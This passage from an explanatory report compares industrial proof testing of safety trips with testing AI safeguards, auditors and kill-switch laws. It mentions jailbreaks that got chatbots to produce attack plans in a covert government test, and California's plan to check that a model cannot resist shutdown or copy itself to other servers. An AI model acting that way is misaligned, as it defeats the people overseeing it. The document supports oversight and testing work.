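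With AI models, releasing the model to fewer people is often a better measure than relying on an untested filter. If a developer would offer a model to the public with or without a filter, adding an untested one probably helps, provided it doesn't block too many harmless requests. But if the public has access only because of the filter, and the developer would otherwise have offered the model only to vetted researchers, the fair comparison is between a public model with an untested filter and a restricted model without one. The restricted model may well be safer.

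An owner who keeps an unproven device can reduce both dangers by maintaining the staff and other protections that would be in place without it, and by setting a date by which the device must pass its tests or be removed. This works only while the owner can still change the decision, so a developer that plans to publish an open-weight model needs evidence before the release that its safeguards work.

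## Retesting in service, and who checks the results

When a company relies on a device, it relies on tests that show the device's condition on a particular day. The trip on the petrol tank will stand in the rain for years while technicians work on it and managers change the pumps, and an AI developer may replace its model within weeks. Proof tests keep the evidence up to date, but a badly written one can miss faults, and the test at Buncefield could even disable the switch.

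### Writing a proof test

*Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) divides the work into five stages. The method draws on Green's two decades as an engineer at major-hazard sites and as a consultant.

1. Draft the procedure from the failure analysis, the manufacturers' manuals and engineers' experience. It should look for every hidden fault that the PFD calculation assumes it will find.
2. Have a senior, competent person carry out the draft on the real equipment.
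3. If that person can't follow the draft as written, change it and try it out again.
4. Make sure that the people who will do the routine tests are competent, preferably through a formal assessment.
5. Review the procedure while it is in use, especially when someone modifies the equipment or maintenance staff suggest a better method.

People may skip the second stage because a draft can look complete on paper. At Buncefield, a careful trial of the switch's test could have revealed what the padlock was for.

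The procedure also has to state what counts as a pass. For the tank's trip, it would give the level at which the sensor should act, with a tolerance, and how quickly the valve must close. The technician would also cut the signal and the air supply to check that the valve closes without them. A simpler test, such as raising the float and watching the valve move, doesn't show whether the sensor acts at the right level.

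Good tests can be expensive. In one of Green and Bell's examples, a single test costs £137,550, of which £136,000 is lost production from stopping the plant for eight hours. This gives managers a reason to postpone the test. Green and Bell suggest that it may be worth spending more on the original design to reduce these costs. A design that staff can test without stopping the plant makes frequent testing practical.

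### Recording the condition as found

If a technician frees a sticky float before testing the trip, they will record a pass, and the trip will appear to have been working all year. Green and Bell therefore want staff to test a device as they find it, before any repair, even if they are about to scrap it. Staff then repair the device, test it again and record its condition as they leave it.

The record should also show whether a device that failed its test would still have worked when needed. A trip that acts a little early fails its test but would still have prevented the overflow, whereas a disconnected one would not have. Green and Bell want the reviewer of these records to have enough authority to order repairs.

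Test results can also show that a device is getting worse while it still passes. Suppose the valve takes two minutes to close in the first year, three in the second and four in the third. It has passed every time, but if the trend continues, it will reach the six-minute limit in about two years.

Test instruments can be wrong too. If a calibration shows that a pressure gauge was faulty, staff have to recheck the equipment they tested with it since the gauge was last known to be good. AI developers can apply the same rule to the programs that grade their red team's results. A developer that finds a grader has been missing successful attacks should fix the grader and rescore the earlier tests.

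### Comparing the records with the assumptions

Proof tests also show whether the failure rate in the original calculation was right. Green and Bell give the example of 750 similar devices that run for ten years and fail 52 times, 14 of them dangerously. Dividing 14 by the devices' combined 65.7 million hours gives about 0.0000002 dangerous failures an hour. They consider simple division good enough when there are more than ten failures. With fewer, the analyst needs a statistical method that allows for chance.

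The calculation for the tank's trip assumed 0.000001 dangerous faults an hour. At that rate, a company with 100 similar trips would expect about three faults in three and a half years. If its tests found seven, the company should probably assume a higher rate, because the chance of finding seven or more at the original rate is only about 4%. Seven faults in that time is about 0.0000023 an hour for each trip, which gives a PFD of 0.01 with yearly tests, twice the limit. Testing every six months would bring the PFD down to 0.005, if the tests found every fault.

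Green and Bell would generally change the assumed rate only if the records are worse than expected. A company therefore shouldn't use a short run of good results to justify testing less often.

Staff should also log every real demand, because the required PFD depends on how often demands occur. The depot expected one a century. Two demands in three years would suggest that this estimate was too low, even if the trip worked both times, because the chance of that many at the expected rate is less than one in 2,000. If demands really came that often, the trip would need a PFD of about 0.00008, which is SIL 4, and the depot would do better to find out why the tank keeps overfilling.

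Time in bypass belongs in the same log, because otherwise nobody would notice that short bypasses for maintenance had added up to a day. Hardware faults already account for 0.0044 of the 0.005 allowed, so a little over five hours in bypass each year would use up the rest, unless someone watches the level during the bypass.

### When to retest an AI safeguard

Industrial proof tests are mostly done at fixed intervals, because parts wear out gradually. Evidence about an AI safeguard is more likely to become outdated because a developer made a change or an attacker learned something new. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all recently released new models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. A developer that retested once a year would often have results only for a product it no longer sold.

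| Event | What may have changed | First tests to run |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | What the model refuses, and how it words harmful answers | Stored attacks on the model and filter together, then new attacks by people |
| A new tool or access route | Whether the filter checks everything and the kill switch reaches everything | A harmless test phrase through the new route, and a halt while an agent is using the new tool |
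| A changed filter threshold | The rates of missed attacks and of wrong blocks | The same harmful and harmless examples at the old and new settings |
| A newly reported attack | The effort needed to defeat the filter | The attack and variations on it, on every model and route |
| An incident | Which protections would have detected or stopped it | A reconstruction on a test copy, with one protection switched on at a time |

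Few developers could spend 5,900 hours on red-teaming after every one of these events, but they can begin by rerunning the stored attacks. If the new version misses many more of them than its predecessor did, that is reason enough to delay it. Even if it stops them all, people still have to try new attacks.

When someone reports a new attack, the developer should also search past conversations for it, because a fix does nothing about people who have already used the attack to get answers.

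The developer may not know that an event has happened. A business customer might connect the model to its payment system without telling anyone, and an attacker who finds a jailbreak may keep it secret. A regular test, perhaps monthly, is a useful backstop for changes nobody reported.

### Evidence from ordinary use

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who report a way past a protection, such as OpenAI's $25,000 biology bounty for GPT-5.5 in 2026. A successful claim proves there is a gap, but an unclaimed prize is hard to interpret. It may be that nobody could find a way past the filter, that few people tried, or that someone found a way and sold it for more. Developers can make the result more useful by asking all participants, including those who fail, to log their hours.

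Continuous red-teaming means paying people to keep attacking a system after its release. Anthropic's paid testers attacked four successive versions of its filter and found at least one high-risk jailbreak in each, so developers should expect to make repairs after the first test. Some companies are also letting outside testers work more closely with their staff, as in OpenAI's new arrangement, which Mowshowitz describes as "somewhat embedded evaluators."

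Developers can also learn from the service's own traffic. Anthropic's plan for customer-held records would let it do this for some business accounts that it couldn't otherwise monitor. As with the tank, the records should cover the time the filter was down or in trial mode as well as the attacks it blocked.

Traffic records can also help estimate how many attacks the filter missed, if the developer has a second way to find attacks. Suppose a filter flags 90 real attacks in a month. Investigators who haven't seen those flags look for suspicious patterns in account activity and find 50 attacks, 40 of which the filter had also flagged. The filter therefore caught 80% of the attacks they found. If it caught the same share of all attacks, there were about 112 that month, and it missed about 22. But if the most careful attackers avoid both methods, both estimates are too low.

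Staff can check the monitoring by sending disguised test requests through the ordinary product every day. If the alerts stop arriving, staff will know within a day that something has broken.

### Who does the testing

A developer's own staff know the system best, can switch the filter off for comparison, and can retest within hours of a change. But they work for a company that loses money if the result delays a release. A hired outsider avoids some of that pressure but still depends on the developer for access and the next contract, and the developer may decide what the outsider examines. The outside review that OpenAI requested after the Hugging Face incident, for example, didn't cover the warning in May.

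Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs," according to CalMatters, a news organisation. He said this is because they want the labs to keep working with them. Without lying, a tester under this pressure might stop after 100 hours instead of 300, or describe a serious gap in milder words.

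A state could reduce the pressure by choosing the tester. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California's Government Operations Agency published in November 2026, recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning evaluations to them. An auditor who annoyed one developer would still get work. Auditors would also give regulators their unredacted findings under the recommendations, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A developer therefore couldn't hide the worst results from regulators. The state could withdraw the licence of an auditor who lacked independence or technical skill.

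Having the state assign auditors wouldn't remove every conflict of interest. AI companies would still pay the auditors, and some of the auditors' staff may hope to work for those companies later. The state would also need officials who know enough to recognise a weak test.

Government investigators can also test without telling the developer. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested the chatbots Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that the GAO randomly assigned two to a bomb scenario and two to an attack on the electricity grid. All four refused at first. The investigators then used known jailbreak techniques, and each chatbot produced an attack plan in under 12 hours.

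The test was realistic because the companies had no chance to prepare and the investigators used the same products as the public. But like ordinary users, the investigators couldn't switch a filter off or read its logs, so the GAO couldn't tell which protection had failed. It also didn't name the company behind each plan, so customers can't use the results to choose a safer product. Four successful attempts don't show how often such attempts succeed. The test covered models available in the spring, and at least Anthropic and OpenAI had newer ones by the time the GAO published its findings on 18 November.

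These arrangements work best together. The developer can run quick tests after every change, and an assigned auditor can repeat a sample of them and try new attacks. Occasional covert tests would show whether the public product performs as well as the version the auditor saw. As with a proof test, the results have to reach someone who can order a repair, and that person should not be able to hide them from the regulator.

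### Rules already on the books

The European Union's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including many used in hiring. Developers must test these systems before sale, against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance. The people overseeing such a system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. This requirement resembles the rules for emergency stops on machines, but it doesn't set a response time or failure rate.

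These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, according to the National Law Review.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of models that pose what it calls systemic risk have had to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Companies that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and to revisit their risk assessment when something important changes. The code's examples of such changes are similar to the events in the table of retests, and include new tools, a different use of the model, and serious incidents or near misses. Signatories also agree to update the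 assessment for their most capable models, generally at least every six months.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework explaining how they deal with specified high-risk situations. A State Assembly analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a jailbreak can spread in hours, so other companies with the same weakness might not hear of it in time.

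Two newer California laws are meant to create a supply of outside testers. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents mandatory outside oversight as a new proposal, which implies that the two laws don't require every developer to use these testers.

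### California's proposal for proving that a shutdown works

California's November recommendations go further than any of these laws. Companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and CalMatters reports that developers of large systems would have to show they can do this in an emergency. The Arabic newspaper Al Bayan's article *California moves to wrest the AI stop button from companies* adds that independent bodies would periodically test the procedures, checking that a model can't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Companies would plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access.

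The state could order a halt if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would apply at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance. These investigations would provide evidence from each real demand, much as the depot's log does.

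The value of a kill-switch demonstration depends on what the law accepts as one. A developer could invite an official to watch one server stop at a quiet time, with every engineer waiting for the order. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left it unclear who triggers a kill switch, what it shuts off and when using it is justified. Nobody can write a good drill without those answers. The law would also need to set a time limit and list the machines and accounts the switch must cover. According to Al Bayan, the recommendations acknowledge that models already running on outside servers are hard to stop. A successful demonstration would therefore be little evidence that those copies could be stopped.

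The recommendations are not binding, and California doesn't yet have the power to order such a shutdown. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law."

### The federal AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require companies to keep a shutdown capability but not to demonstrate it beforehand. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

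After a serious incident, the department could order a company to take any of these steps. The company would confirm that it had done so, and the department would then have to verify this, for example by an audit or inspection. The first official check that a switch works might therefore come after the first emergency. A company could install a stop command, never test it and still believe that it was complying, just as several supervisors at Buncefield believed that a button worked when nobody had connected it.

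The department would also publish standards for shutting systems down. These could describe a proper drill, but they would be voluntary.

Under another provision, a technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. This would give companies a good reason to hold drills, because they could find and repair a fault without risking a fine. But the same wording might excuse a company that had never tested its switch and discovered the fault in an emergency. The bill otherwise sets penalties of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for those involving an emergency order.

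The department would have to consider measures short of a full shutdown, such as slowing a model down or moving the operations that depend on it to an earlier version. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said that suddenly losing a model could disrupt businesses overnight. A fallback is therefore sensible, but it needs its own test. Knight Capital's staff went back to earlier code, and this made their losses worse.

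The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began during such a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill might therefore not have applied to the breach that made it prominent.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July. On 26 November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ended. In the Senate, John Kennedy tried on 16 September to fast-track a separate kill-switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. Rand Paul blocked it, arguing that such a broad requirement could affect search engines and medical software, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over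 superintelligence risks* (2026).

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have the government license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). As introduced, the bill would also prevent states from imposing new duties on developers in areas that include outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors published a summary on 19 November saying that stricter state laws would survive, but the bill's text had not changed a week later. If the original wording became law, California could lose the power to require stricter audits than Congress does.
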